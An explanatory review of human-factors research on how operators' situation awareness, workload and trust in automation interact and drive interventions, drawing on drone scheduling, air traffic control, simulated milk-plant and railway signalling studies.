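# Situation awareness and the loop between workload, trust and intervention in automated systems

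## What situation awareness, workload and trust mean

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, apply the idea wherever someone oversees a mostly automated machine. In a typical case, an operator in charge of several self-steering vehicles has to know what the vehicles are doing, decide how far to trust the software that directs them, and choose when to step in. Each of these affects the others, and under bad conditions a problem with one may make the others worse.

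Clare's 2013 MIT doctoral thesis, *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, describes a simulated command centre of this sort. One operator watches a map with four vehicles on it: a fixed-wing drone, a rotary-wing drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. Software called an automated scheduler plans for the whole team, and the vehicles coordinate the details among themselves. The operator can't steer any single vehicle. She identifies each target they find, approves every missile launch, marks areas to be searched, and accepts or changes the scheduler's plans. Whenever the scheduler has a plan that scores at least five per cent better than the current one, a button flashes green and an alert sounds. Meanwhile, she receives chat messages with intelligence and new orders.

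This arrangement is called supervisory control. Automation controls the system directly, while a person plans, monitors and intervenes. Clare describes the person's role as shifting from vehicle pilot to mission manager. A pilot watching an autopilot and a driver in a self-driving car are in much the same position.

Clare argues that automated scheduling still needs a human operator because the software is brittle. It can weigh only the factors its designers thought to include, so after a change in the weather or a new mission goal, it may produce a plan that scores well by its own criteria but works poorly in practice. An intervention is any action the operator takes to override, redirect or replace what the automation is doing. In Clare's simulation, operators can intervene by marking a new search area, asking for a new plan, changing the priorities the scheduler uses to score plans, or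 trying to force a particular task into the schedule. The designers wanted operators to do all of these.

### Three levels of awareness

The standard definition of situation awareness comes from Mica Endsley, an engineer who proposed it in 1988 and built a full theory on it in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995). She defines it as the "perception of the elements in the environment within a volume of time and ...", an understanding of what those elements mean, and a projection of their state in the near future.

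On the four-vehicle map, perception might be the operator seeing that the rotary-wing drone has turned towards base and that the north-east corner is still dark, meaning unsearched. Comprehension would be understanding that the drone is going home to refuel, that no other vehicle is heading for the corner, and that the last chat message put a hostile target there. Projection would be expecting the corner to still be unsearched in five minutes, by which time the target will probably have moved on. She can make a mistake at any level. She might not see the drone turn, or see it and take it for a malfunction, or understand that it is refuelling but not think about the gap it leaves in the search.

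Clare considers perception especially important in this kind of work, since an operator can hardly respond in time to a change she hasn't noticed. Endsley identifies attention and working memory as the main limits on awareness, so an overloaded operator is likely to lose some awareness. Mental models, which are learned pictures of how a system behaves, help people get around those limits. For example, someone who knows that drones return home to refuel doesn't have to work out why one has turned.

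Endsley distinguishes awareness from the decision it informs and from the performance that follows. An operator can read the map correctly and still choose a bad plan because she is badly trained or has the wrong priorities. She can also choose well and then click the wrong button, or miss the gap in the north-east and still succeed because the target wandered into the boat's path. The outcome of a mission therefore doesn't prove that awareness was good or poor, so researchers have to measure awareness separately. Some critics doubt that the concept explains errors at all.

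### Workload, and two ways to measure it

Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited mental capacity. Clare distinguishes it from task load, which is the amount of work the system assigns to the operator. Four vehicles and ten targets are the same task load for every operator, but they create a higher workload for a novice than for someone who has run the mission fifty times.

Clare follows a principle that dates back to the psychologists Yerkes and Dodson in 1908, that extra demand improves performance up to a point and harms it beyond that. Bored operators also perform badly. The problem that matters here is attentional overload, when tasks demand more attention than the operator has, so she misses some information or fails to understand it.

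One way to measure workload is to ask people how demanding a task was. The usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. Because people mean different things when they call a task demanding, it has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. NASA calls it the gold standard for measuring subjective workload, though NASA also developed it.

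In the full version the participant rates each scale, usually from 0 to 100, with a high number on the performance scale meaning that the task went badly. She then goes through all fifteen possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to her workload. A scale's weight is the number of times that she picked it, so the six weights add up to fifteen:

Overall workload = (sum of each rating × its weight) ÷ 15

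Suppose our operator rates mental demand 80, temporal demand 70, effort 60, frustration 50, performance 40 and physical demand 10, and her weights in the same order are 5, 4, 3, 1, 2 and 0. Her score is 990 ÷ 15, or 66. A plain average of the six ratings would give about 52, mostly because it includes the low physical demand of her seated job, which the weighted score leaves out. Researchers often skip the weighting to save time, but comparing unweighted scores with weighted ones is risky. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) argues for the full version because it yields more insight and places only a reasonable burden on the people who fill it in.

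The questionnaire has weaknesses. In *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database, George Mason University's catalogue of research scales, reviewers found that the source paper included a test of validity but no measure of reliability, meaning how consistently the scale measures. This gap in one early paper doesn't show that the scale is unreliable. A more practical problem is that people normally fill in the questionnaire after the task, when a bad two minutes in the middle no longer stands out from the rest.

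Utilisation, the share of time that the operator is busy with tasks, avoids that problem because a computer can log it continuously without interrupting anybody. In one set of 20-minute missions that Clare analysed, utilisation fell from about 60 per cent at the start to about 30 per cent at the end, a decline that a single score at the end of the mission would not have shown.

But utilisation is a proxy for workload, and Clare treats it as one. Ten seconds of routine clicking count the same as ten seconds of deciding whether to fire on a target. An operator who is worrying about part of the map but not using the mouse may count as idle. When utilisation and the questionnaire disagree, there is no general rule for which to believe.

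### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. Most researchers on automation start from this definition. The agent may be a machine or another person. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) point out in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that trust becomes relevant only when the human is unsure that the automation will perform and something is at risk if it doesn't.

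Lee and See deliberately called trust an "attitude", because other researchers had defined it as a belief, an intention or a behaviour. In their account, beliefs about the automation shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, and reliance, the act of leaving a task to the automation, is the behaviour. Another much-cited definition, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to an intention. *Trust Us*, a later paper on trust in AI, reconciles the two definitions with a simple model in which a person weighs the attitude against the perceived risk to form the intention.

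People often rely on things they don't trust. An operator who doubts the scheduler may accept its plan anyway because they have three targets to identify. Lee and See mention the reverse case, in which operators trust the automation and intend to use it but don't have time to engage it. Researchers can't observe trust directly, so they must infer it from questionnaires, behaviour or bodily signals. If they infer low trust from frequent intervention, their experiment can't test whether low trust leads to intervention, because they have already assumed that it does.

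Whether trust is good or bad depends on what the automation can do. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between trust and the automation's capability. Overtrust is trust above what that capability warrants, and undertrust, which they call distrust, is trust below it. Trust can also be more or less specific. An operator might sensibly trust the scheduler to send drones home for fuel but doubt its choice of where to search. The answer to a single question about "trust in the system" would average these two levels of trust and so describe neither accurately.

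In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley sorted how people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it, often because of repeated false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without thinking about the people left to do the rest. Lee and See later connected overtrust with misuse and undertrust with disuse. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who undermined the benefits of automated controllers by rejecting them.

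The mill operators could refuse to use the machine, but the operator with four vehicles can't switch off the scheduler, because Clare's simulation has no manual mode. If the operator trusts the scheduler too little, she can only keep correcting it.

### The proposed loop

Clare describes a loop that might begin when an operator trusts the scheduler too little and so intervenes too often. Each intervention takes time and attention, so her workload rises. Once it rises too far, her situation awareness deteriorates, and she overlooks or misunderstands changes on the map. She then picks bad moments to intervene, or fails to update her expectations of how the system should be performing, and the results get worse. Poor results and poor situation awareness lower her trust further, so she intervenes even more.

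Written out link by link, with a plus where the two things move in the same direction and a minus where they move in opposite directions, the circle is:

1. Trust to intervention: minus. Less trust, more intervention.
2. Intervention to workload: plus. More intervention, more workload.
3. Workload to awareness: minus, at least when workload is already high.
4. Awareness to results: plus. Poorer awareness, poorer results.
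5. Results to trust: plus. Poorer results, less trust.

The number of minus signs in a loop determines its type, because each one reverses the direction of a change. If the number is even, the reversals cancel out and the loop is reinforcing, meaning that a change leads to further change in the same direction. An odd number makes a balancing loop, in which a change leads to a correction in the opposite direction, as when a thermostat turns on the heat in a cold room. The circle above has two minus signs, so it is reinforcing. It can also run the other way, with rising trust leading to fewer interruptions, clearer awareness, better results and more trust.

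If the operator's interventions are good, there is a shorter route from intervention directly to better results. When trust falls, the operator steps in, the results improve and trust recovers. This loop has one minus sign, between trust and intervention, so it is balancing. Clare built a computer model of how an operator's trust, workload and results change during a mission, and it includes this balancing loop along with a separate overload loop that has little effect while workload is low or moderate. Whether an operator spirals or recovers therefore depends on which loop is stronger at the time, which can't be determined from the signs alone.

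The signs also don't show how far a spiral would go. If a loss of ten points of trust leads, after one pass around the loop, to a further loss of five, then two and a half, and so on, the total loss approaches twenty points. If a loss of ten leads to a further loss of twelve, the total keeps growing until something else limits it, such as the time the operator has to intervene.

Clare presents the reinforcing loop as a reason for building his computer model, and in that passage he cites no experiment that follows an operator through the whole loop. Each link is a separate claim that could be false. An intervention might save more work than it creates. Poor results might not change the operator's trust if she doesn't notice them or blames herself. And an intervention is premature only if leaving the automation alone, or waiting longer, would have given a better result, which nobody can establish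 by counting how often the operator stepped in.

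## How overload reduces awareness: air traffic controllers

Much of the research on workload and awareness comes from air traffic control. An en route controller watches one sector of airspace on a radar display and keeps the aircraft in it apart by giving pilots instructions, called clearances, over the radio. Traffic varies through the day, so researchers can see what a controller loses track of as the sector fills up.

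### From too much demand to lost awareness

In Endsley's 1995 theory, overload first affects attention. A controller can't look at the whole display at once, so she checks the aircraft in turn. If each check takes three seconds, she needs 24 seconds to check eight aircraft and 48 to check sixteen. In 48 seconds, a jet flying at 480 knots covers more than six miles, and American rules in the 1990s required five miles between aircraft at the same height. She can finish sooner only by skipping some aircraft, and people under pressure tend to skip many and focus on the problem in front of them. Endsley calls this attentional narrowing. It works well if the controller has picked the right problem, but she can't tell whether she has, because she has stopped looking at everything else.

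Comprehension depends on working memory, which holds only a few facts at a time and loses them quickly. To understand that two aircraft are in conflict, a controller may have to combine both altitudes, one aircraft's rate of descent and an instruction she gave a minute ago. If a third pilot calls while she is doing this, she may forget one of these facts and fail to recognize the conflict, even though she had all the information she needed.

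Projection needs the same working memory and more time. The controller has to use her mental model to predict where both aircraft will be in two minutes. If she has no spare capacity, she may assume that both will carry on as they are, which is wrong when one levels off or starts to climb more slowly. Mistakes at one level of awareness also cause mistakes at the levels above it, since she can't project the path of an aircraft she never noticed.

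In Endsley's theory, several factors soften these limits. An experienced controller recognises a slow climber underneath a fast descender as one familiar pattern, which takes up less of her working memory than four separate facts would. She also knows how that pattern usually turns out, which saves her much of the work of projection. Well-practised actions need little attention. She uses her goals to decide where to look, so when she is concerned with separation, she can concentrate on converging pairs and mostly ignore an aircraft flying away from all the others. An alarm or a strange reading can still pull her attention elsewhere and change her goal.

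Controllers also use their mental models to fill gaps with default values. If a controller hasn't checked how fast an airliner is climbing, she can assume it climbs like others of its type. Such assumptions are usually right, and she couldn't manage a busy day without them. When one is wrong, her picture of the traffic contains an error, but it still seems complete and she is confident in it. Experience therefore raises the load a controller can handle, but it also makes some of her mistakes harder to notice.

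### Freezing the simulation

To test any of this, researchers need to measure what a person knows at a given moment. Endsley introduced a method for this in 1988, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers freeze a simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blank the screens and ask her, for example, where the aircraft are, which are climbing and which will lose separation. They then compare her answers with the simulator's record.

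An alternative is to ask people to rate their own awareness, but a controller who has missed an aircraft doesn't know to lower her rating. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, a review of the problems facing military operators who supervise automation, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan consider self-ratings of limited use for measuring awareness. They also report objections that SAGAT's freezes may disrupt the task and that people who expect questions may start memorising things they would normally ignore.

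Another objection is that questioning controllers while the screen is blank tests their memory. A controller doesn't need to remember an aircraft's speed if she knows where to find it on the display. Endsley answers that people actively working in a simulation reliably recall the details that matter to their task. This is evidence that SAGAT can detect awareness, but someone who fails to recall a detail may still have been aware of it, so low scores are harder to interpret than high ones.

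Independent reviewers have been cautious. Salmon et al., in *Situation awareness measurement*, found no technique yet that was valid and reliable for measuring situation awareness in military command and control. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of fourteen earlier reviews, is more favourable. It covers 38 tools and reports that SAGAT has the most extensive evidence of validity, with some concerns about its practicality.

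### Fourteen recreated errors

Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload in a Passive Air Traffic Control Task*, adapted SAGAT to study real mistakes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) records an operational error when a controller lets aircraft get closer than the rules allow. Endsley and Rodgers recreated fourteen of these errors from the Atlanta control centre, using an FAA system that replayed the radar picture synchronised with the radio recordings.

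Twenty experienced Atlanta controllers took part. Each watched replays of up to three errors from airspace they were certified to control, and four controllers saw each error. Each replay covered the ten minutes before the error and froze twice, first two minutes before the error and then when separation was lost. At each freeze, the controllers marked every aircraft they knew of on a sector map that showed no aircraft, answered questions about each one, and used the NASA-TLX to rate the workload they would expect if they were controlling that traffic themselves.

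On average there were about 13 aircraft at a freeze, with a range from 4 to 23. The controllers reported 8 of them, or 67.1 per cent, and placed them an average of 9.6 miles from their true positions. The other scores count only the aircraft that a controller had reported:

| What the controllers had to know | Correct |
|---|---|
| Altitude, within 300 feet | 59.7% |
| Climbing, descending or level | 66.4% |
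| Heading, within 15 degrees | 48.4% |
| Turning or flying straight | 35.1% |
| Speed, within 10 knots | 28.0% |
| Number in the call sign | 38.4% |
| Who controls the aircraft, now or within two minutes | 73.8% |

The paper's figure for the letters at the start of the call sign, which identify the airline, is 73.8 per cent in the text and 79.9 per cent in the table.

Scores varied more on the questions about comprehension and projection. Controllers identified 63.5 per cent of the aircraft that would leave the sector within two minutes, but only 23.2 per cent of those that hadn't yet finished carrying out a clearance. They seem to have moved on to other traffic after giving or hearing an instruction. They did best on separation, naming 86.2 per cent of the pairs of aircraft that had lost it or soon would. But Endsley and Rodgers didn't penalise false alarms, so a controller who named every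 pair that looked close would have scored well.

As the number of aircraft rose, the share that controllers reported fell, and it fell quickly above roughly eight to ten. The number of aircraft accounted for about a third of the variation in this share. Part of the fall may reflect a fixed limit on how many aircraft a person can track. A controller who can track only eight will report all of eight but half of sixteen, even if her memory is no worse. But controllers also became less accurate about the position, altitude, speed, heading and call sign of the aircraft they did report, which such a limit wouldn't explain. These effects were much smaller. The largest, on speed, accounted for 15 per cent of the variation, and the effect on heading accounted for less than 4 per cent.

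The score for separation didn't fall. Endsley and Rodgers conclude that controllers under load stop tracking less important information so they can keep track of the most important. This is sensible, and it's what the theory predicts if goals direct attention.

Other counts in the same paper suggest that the protection was less complete. In ten of the fourteen replays, none of the four controllers named the pair about to lose separation when asked two minutes before the error. This is partly excusable, because the question asked what would happen if the aircraft kept to their current courses, and some of the errors involved a mistaken instruction. That excuse didn't apply at the second freeze, when at least one controller still failed to report the problem in eight of the fourteen replays. In five of those eight, at least one of the two aircraft was missing from the controller's map. The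 paper doesn't explain how these counts fit with the 86.2 per cent.

The statistical tests also treat 112 freezes as separate observations, although they came from only 20 people, so the results look firmer than they are. The controllers were watching somebody else's traffic, which probably lowered their scores. In a similar 1991 test by Mogford and Tansley, trainees who were controlling simulated traffic themselves got 73 per cent of altitudes and 53 per cent of speeds right, well above the Atlanta veterans. The figure of eight to ten aircraft is therefore not a reliable limit for a working controller. The order in which the controllers stopped keeping track of details is probably more reliable, since the trainees also did better on position and altitude than on speed.

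### Failures of perception with other causes

Jones and Endsley (1996) classified the awareness errors in reports that pilots and controllers had voluntarily sent to a NASA safety database. Among pilots, 76 per cent of the errors were failures of perception. Endsley's scheme counts a failure of perception whenever someone lacks a piece of information, including when the system never supplied it or displayed it badly. The figure therefore includes errors that had nothing to do with overload, although people often cite it as evidence that operators miss things because they are overloaded.

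The controllers' reports show how much difference this makes. Endsley and Rodgers give the breakdown for the 33 incidents that involved controllers, in which 69 per cent of the problems were failures of perception, 19 per cent of comprehension and 12 per cent of projection. Among the failures of perception:

- In 51.5 per cent, the controller failed to monitor information that was there.
- In 18.2 per cent, the information wasn't available.
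- In another 18.2 per cent, the controller forgot it, often under high workload.
- The rest were split evenly between information that was hard to detect and information that the controller misread.

Jones and Endsley attributed 53 per cent of the failures to monitor to distraction by another task, and only 17.6 per cent to high workload itself. The sample was so small that the second figure represents about three cases. Distraction also involves competition for attention, but it can happen to someone with only two things to do. Overload is therefore a cause of lost awareness in these reports, but not the usual one. Because the reports were voluntary, nobody knows how well they represent errors in general.

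### How lost awareness delays the work

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. Awareness affects performance partly through delay, which matters especially when one operator serves many vehicles.

Cummings and Mitchell divided the time that an unmanned vehicle spends waiting for its operator into three parts. A vehicle may wait in a queue while the operator is busy with another one, and it then waits while she works out what to do with it. It may also wait because she hasn't realised that it needs her, which they call waiting time from a loss of situation awareness. Better queue-management software can't remove this last delay, because the operator isn't choosing to put the vehicle off.

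Reduced awareness also distorts utilisation, the usual measure of workload. Suppose an operator supervises three vehicles, each of which works alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of her time. If their requests never overlap, she is busy for 90 seconds in every 120, a utilisation of 75 per cent. If she takes an extra 15 seconds to notice each request, the cycle lengthens to 135 seconds and her utilisation falls to 67 per cent. Her measured workload is lower, even though she is noticing requests late and the vehicles are getting less done.

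### The 70 per cent rule and the inverted U

Designers often use a rule of thumb that performance falls once an operator's utilisation passes about 70 per cent. The rule is based partly on an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain in which people redirected simulated Tomahawk missiles in flight. Each person supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles, and new targets appeared every two or four minutes. Cummings and colleagues report that performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, at both target rates. In a 2007 paper, Cummings and Guerlain wrote that performance declined at about 70 per cent utilisation and suggested that the figure might apply to other tasks.

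There is a good reason to expect trouble well before an operator is busy all the time. Tasks arrive irregularly, so they queue up even when she has enough time for them on average. In the simplest queueing model, where tasks arrive at random, vary in length and get served one at a time, the average wait is

Average wait = average task length × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

If a task takes 30 seconds on average, the wait is 30 seconds at 50 per cent utilisation, 70 seconds at 70 per cent, two minutes at 80 per cent and four and a half minutes at 90 per cent. The wait grows faster as utilisation rises, with no sudden change at 70 per cent. The utilisation at which this delay becomes a problem depends on how long a task can safely wait. A drone can circle for two minutes with little risk, but two converging aircraft can't wait that long.

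The rule also doesn't account for how hard each task is, so 70 per cent is a reasonable warning level for tasks like the missile experiment but a poor limit for other tasks unless it has been tested on them. The average operator in Clare's missions never reached 70 per cent, though an individual could still have exceeded it during a busy two minutes.

The rule rests on a principle that Clare takes from Yerkes and Dodson, which researchers usually draw as an inverted U. The original experiment measured how quickly mice learned to tell two boxes apart when they got electric shocks of different strengths for choosing wrongly. It did not study workload in the modern sense, but later researchers borrowed the shape, and Cummings and colleagues label their own version an adaptation. The missile results they offer as an example show only the right-hand side of the curve. Performance held up at 8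 and 12 missiles and fell at 16. To find the left-hand side, the experimenters would have had to give some people too little to do.

Underload matters in air traffic control too, and the National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997) says studies of controllers' workload should consider the whole range from low to high. But a curve whose peak moves with the task, the training and the person can fit almost any result after the fact. It's much less useful for predicting when a particular operator will fail.

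### When workload and awareness come apart

One of the fourteen errors in the Atlanta study happened with only two aircraft in the sector and another with three, so overload is an unlikely explanation for either. The controllers' workload ratings rose between the first freeze and the second, but their recall didn't change significantly and the number of aircraft hadn't risen. Endsley and Rodgers couldn't tell whether high workload had helped cause the errors or whether watching an error made people rate the work as harder.

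Workload and awareness can rise together. Keeping track of traffic takes effort, so a controller who does it well may report a high workload, while one who relaxes may report a low workload and know very little about the traffic. Workload reduces awareness only when the task needs more effort than the person can give. If researchers pool people on both sides of that point, the two effects may partly cancel out.

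A more recent experiment shows how much the relationship between workload and awareness varies between people. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, had people operate unmanned vehicles that were inspecting a space station. On average, awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload rose, as the theory predicts. The researchers measured workload by asking participants and by giving them a secondary task. For half the participants, awareness was related to only one of these measures, and for 30 per cent it was related to neither. The average supports a negative link from workload to awareness, but a designer who relied on that link to tell when a particular operator was losing awareness would often be wrong.

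How hard a task feels can also depend on what came just before it. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed people seven-second clips of simulated drones. Partway through each clip one drone vanished, and the viewer had to say what colour it had been and rate the mental workload from 1 to 7. In the first of two studies, 16 people watched swarms of 4 to 20 drones that grew or shrank by two from one clip to the next, or stayed the same size. Compared with clips that followed a swarm of the same size, people tended to rate the work as harder after a decrease and easier after an increase. Accuracy hardly changed in either case.

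In the second study, with 18 people and swarms of up to 24 drones, the pattern for larger changes was nearly the opposite. People spotted the missing drone less often when the swarm grew by eight or more, and more often when it shrank by that much. The differences in rated workload faded, although Hunt and colleagues had predicted that bigger jumps would push workload further from its usual level. They interpret the result as a mental reset, in which a large enough change erases the effect of the previous clip.

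These are small effects in small samples of online volunteers, and spotting a missing drone tests only perception. Still, the first study suggests that workload can stay high after demand has dropped. If that holds for longer tasks, an operator who has just finished a burst of interventions may still feel overloaded when she is logged as idle, and a designer who gives her more work once her utilisation falls may do so too soon.

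## How trust governs intervention: a simulated plant and a railway control room

Clare's loop begins with an operator who trusts the automation too little and so intervenes too much. People also override machines for reasons other than low trust, and sometimes they leave a machine alone although they don't trust it at all, so the link between trust and intervention is less obvious than it sounds. Much of the early evidence on this link comes from a simulated dairy.

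### The milk plant

The psychologist Neville Moray ran these experiments, first with Bonnie Muir and then with John Lee. Volunteers controlled a computer simulation of a plant that pasteurises milk. Jieun Lee rebuilt the simulation at the University of Tsukuba to repeat Muir's work, and describes the task in detail in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020).

Raw milk flows into a vat, a pump sends it through a heater, and a valve sorts it by temperature. In Jieun Lee's version of the simulation, milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurised and goes to the output vat. Hotter milk has burned and goes to waste, while cooler milk returns to the first vat. The operator tries to produce as much pasteurised milk as possible. She adjusts the steam that heats the milk, and she can either type in a target pump rate or switch the pump to automatic, which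 matches its rate to the incoming flow. Switching the pump back to manual is a clear case of intervention, and the computer can log how long she spends in each mode.

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, gave some operators a faulty pump that ran at the wrong rate or displayed the wrong rate. The error was either constant, so that an operator could learn to allow for it, or variable. After each session, the operators rated their overall trust in the pump and several qualities that might explain that trust, such as the pump's competence and predictability.

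Their trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the pump was. They used automation they trusted and preferred to do the job by hand when they distrusted it. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust significantly, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. This matters for the loop because trust can fall without results getting worse. A scheduler that sends a drone on an odd but harmless detour might lose some of the operator's trust, and she might then start making corrections that do make the results worse.

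Later experiments did not reproduce part of this work. Muir had expected trust in a machine to grow as trust between people supposedly does, based first on its predictability, then on its dependability, and finally on faith that it will cope with new situations. She and Moray found nearly the reverse, with faith the best predictor of trust at first. Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with twelve male students, and later with engineering students of both sexes. Dependability was generally the best predictor throughout. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the replication as failed.

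That failure concerns how trust develops, so we can't infer much from it about whether people take over from a pump they distrust. Jieun Lee's more relevant result is that faults of every type had a relatively small effect on trust in the rebuilt plant. Trust may therefore be less fragile than it seemed among Muir and Moray's operators, at least for people who grew up with automated machines.

### How trust falls and recovers

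Lee and Moray's experiments tracked trust from one trial to the next. In his dissertation from this work, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee (1992) found that the effects of a fault, whether brief or continuous, were spread over several trials, a pattern researchers call inertia.

Suppose an operator's trust in a pump is 8 out of 10, and that a perfect trial justifies trust of 8 but a faulty one only 2. After each trial, her trust moves 40 per cent of the way towards the level that trial justifies. One faulty trial lowers it to 5.6. Three perfect trials then raise it to about 6.6, 7.1 and 7.5, which is still below its level before the fault. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, built a similar rule into a mathematical model of when operators rely on automation.

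If the fault never went away, this arithmetic would take her trust steadily down towards 2. But in the experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992, as Jieun Lee describes it, trust was lowest when the fault first appeared and then partly recovered while the fault continued. Perhaps the operators had learned to work around the fault. If so, they were judging how well they could run the plant with this pump rather than counting its errors.

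Inertia slows the loop, so one bad result is unlikely to send an operator into a spiral and one good result won't get her out of it. Intervention can also cut off the evidence that would restore her trust. Gao and Lee point out that when automation carries out actions, an operator may only be able to judge it while it is running. An operator who has switched the pump to manual may never find out that the automatic control now works. Clare's operator is better off here because she can't switch the scheduler off and keeps seeing its plans.

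In the last of his four experiments, John Lee found that operators checked untrusted automation more often. Checking takes attention, so falling trust could add to workload even before operators intervene.

### Trust against self-confidence

Trust alone couldn't explain when people took over. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) note in *Understanding Is Key* that operators in the pasteurisation studies turned to unreliable automation when they could no longer manage the plant by hand, for example during faults, because it was still better than what they could do themselves.

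Lee and Moray therefore also asked operators how confident they were in their own manual control. They proposed that an operator chooses automation when her trust in it exceeds her self-confidence, and manual control otherwise. Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin (2016), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, put the second half of the rule more cautiously, writing that people whose confidence exceeds their trust will "often" forgo the automation. Under the strict rule, an operator who rates her trust at 4 and her self-confidence at 2 leaves the pump on automatic, while one who rates them at 6 and 8 takes over, even though she trusts the automation more.

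John Lee tested this idea with a time-series model, which predicts a quantity from how it and related quantities have changed over time. Together, trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias towards manual or automatic control accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the plant's three automatic controllers. In another experiment, the model also described how operators used automation under different fault conditions.

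Those are high figures for psychology, but they don't show the effect of trust alone. They include the individual biases, which matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation, and models of this type can gain a lot from people's tendency to keep doing what they were just doing. Operators were also reluctant to switch modes. If an operator stays on automatic until her self-confidence is well above her trust, her trust could fall for some time with no visible effect. One more small fault could then make her take over completely, and a researcher who saw only the switch would probably blame that fault.

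Self-confidence also complicates the loop, because a poor result can feed the spiral or stop it depending on whom the operator blames. Suppose her trust is 5 and her self-confidence is 7, so she intervenes, and the result is poor. If she blames the automation and her trust drops to 4, the gap widens and she has more reason to intervene. If she blames herself and her self-confidence drops to 4, below her trust, she should hand the task back. Clare's loop leaves out self-confidence, so in it poor results can only lead to more intervention.

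Later work broadly supports the comparison between trust and self-confidence. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, ran three experiments in which people could choose whether to use automation. They managed a simulated warehouse in the first and looked for hostile ships in the other two. People used the automation more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence. Making the warehouse task harder changed neither their self-confidence nor how much they used the automation. When the ship task had four levels of difficulty, automation use differed between the easiest and the hardest.

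In the last experiment, Patton found that the perceived demands of the task also influenced people's use of the automation. If people hand over more work when they feel overloaded, as Lee and Moray's operators seem to have done during faults, workload and intervention would form a balancing loop. Intervening would raise the operator's workload, which would make her stop intervening. She might still end up worse off if she had by then lost track of what the automation was doing.

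### Railway signallers

Volunteers in a simulated dairy have little experience of the plant, and their mistakes have no real consequences. Balfe and colleagues instead studied people who supervise automation for a living. On parts of the British railway, software called Automated Route Setting (ARS) reads the timetable, sets a route for each train and decides which trains get priority when some are late. A signaller watches the software and can step in by setting a route before it does, or by disabling it on one stretch of track. ARS doesn't show which route it is about to set, so the signaller has to predict this from experience.

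The study covered eight workstations in four signalling centres, with three observations at each. Every observation ran from 4:30 to 6:00 p.m., so the signallers at a given workstation faced nearly identical traffic. Every five seconds, the observer recorded whether the signaller was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated to signalling ("quiet time"). Twenty-one signallers took part, three of them twice. All were men with at least five years' experience of ARS. Each then rated his agreement with nineteen statements about the software on a five-point scale.

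On average, the signallers spent 48 per cent of the time only monitoring, 22 per cent on quiet time and 9 per cent intervening. Individuals differed widely. One signaller spent 1 per cent of his time intervening and another spent 19 per cent. The few sessions with more serious disruption weren't the ones with the most intervention.

Balfe and colleagues compared each man with the others at the same workstation and sorted them into low, medium and high interveners. They left out repeat questionnaires and two disrupted sessions, which gave them eight low interveners and five high ones. The low interveners agreed more with seven statements, or disagreed more where the statement was negative:

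- They trusted ARS overall.
- They understood how it works.
- They understood why it makes its decisions.
- It gives explicit information about what it intends to do.
- They could rely on it to function as it should.
- They felt certain it would cope, even without a reason to expect this.
- It was not "very unpredictable".

The groups did not differ on any of the statements about the software's competence. Balfe and colleagues conclude that in real safety-critical work, understanding the automation may matter more than its reliability or competence, which had been the main focus of laboratory research.

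A plausible reason is that signallers who know what ARS will do with a late train can wait for it to act. Those who don't know must either set the route themselves first or risk a surprise, so they may well take over even if they think the software is usually right.

The evidence for ranking understanding above competence is weaker than the evidence for a link with trust. Every signaller agreed that ARS performs well in normal conditions, so their answers were too nearly the same to separate the groups. Competence could still be the reason signallers use ARS in the first place. The reliability statement did separate the groups, and with only thirteen men in the sample, its test statistic of 2.4 isn't much lower than the 2.9 and 2.8 for the two statements about understanding.

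The researchers compared 19 statements across monitoring, intervention and quiet time, making 57 comparisons. About three of these would be significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent level. They found nine, seven of them for intervention, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. But someone who agrees with one favourable statement is likely to agree with others, so the seven results are not independent evidence.

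The study also doesn't show whether signallers intervene less because they understand ARS, or understand it because they have left it alone often enough to see what it does. Monitoring didn't differ with trust, unlike in John Lee's experiment. This may be because signallers see watching the screens as part of the job. None of them left his workstation for as long as three minutes.

Most of the signallers thought ARS was less competent than they were. If they had applied Lee and Moray's rule to the whole system, they would have switched it off and set the routes by hand, but only one did. The others seem to have applied something like the rule to each situation separately. They let the software run the ordinary trains and took over where they expected it to do badly. They largely agreed that it performs poorly during disruption, which Balfe and colleagues observe is when signallers have the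 most work, so the software helps them least at those times.

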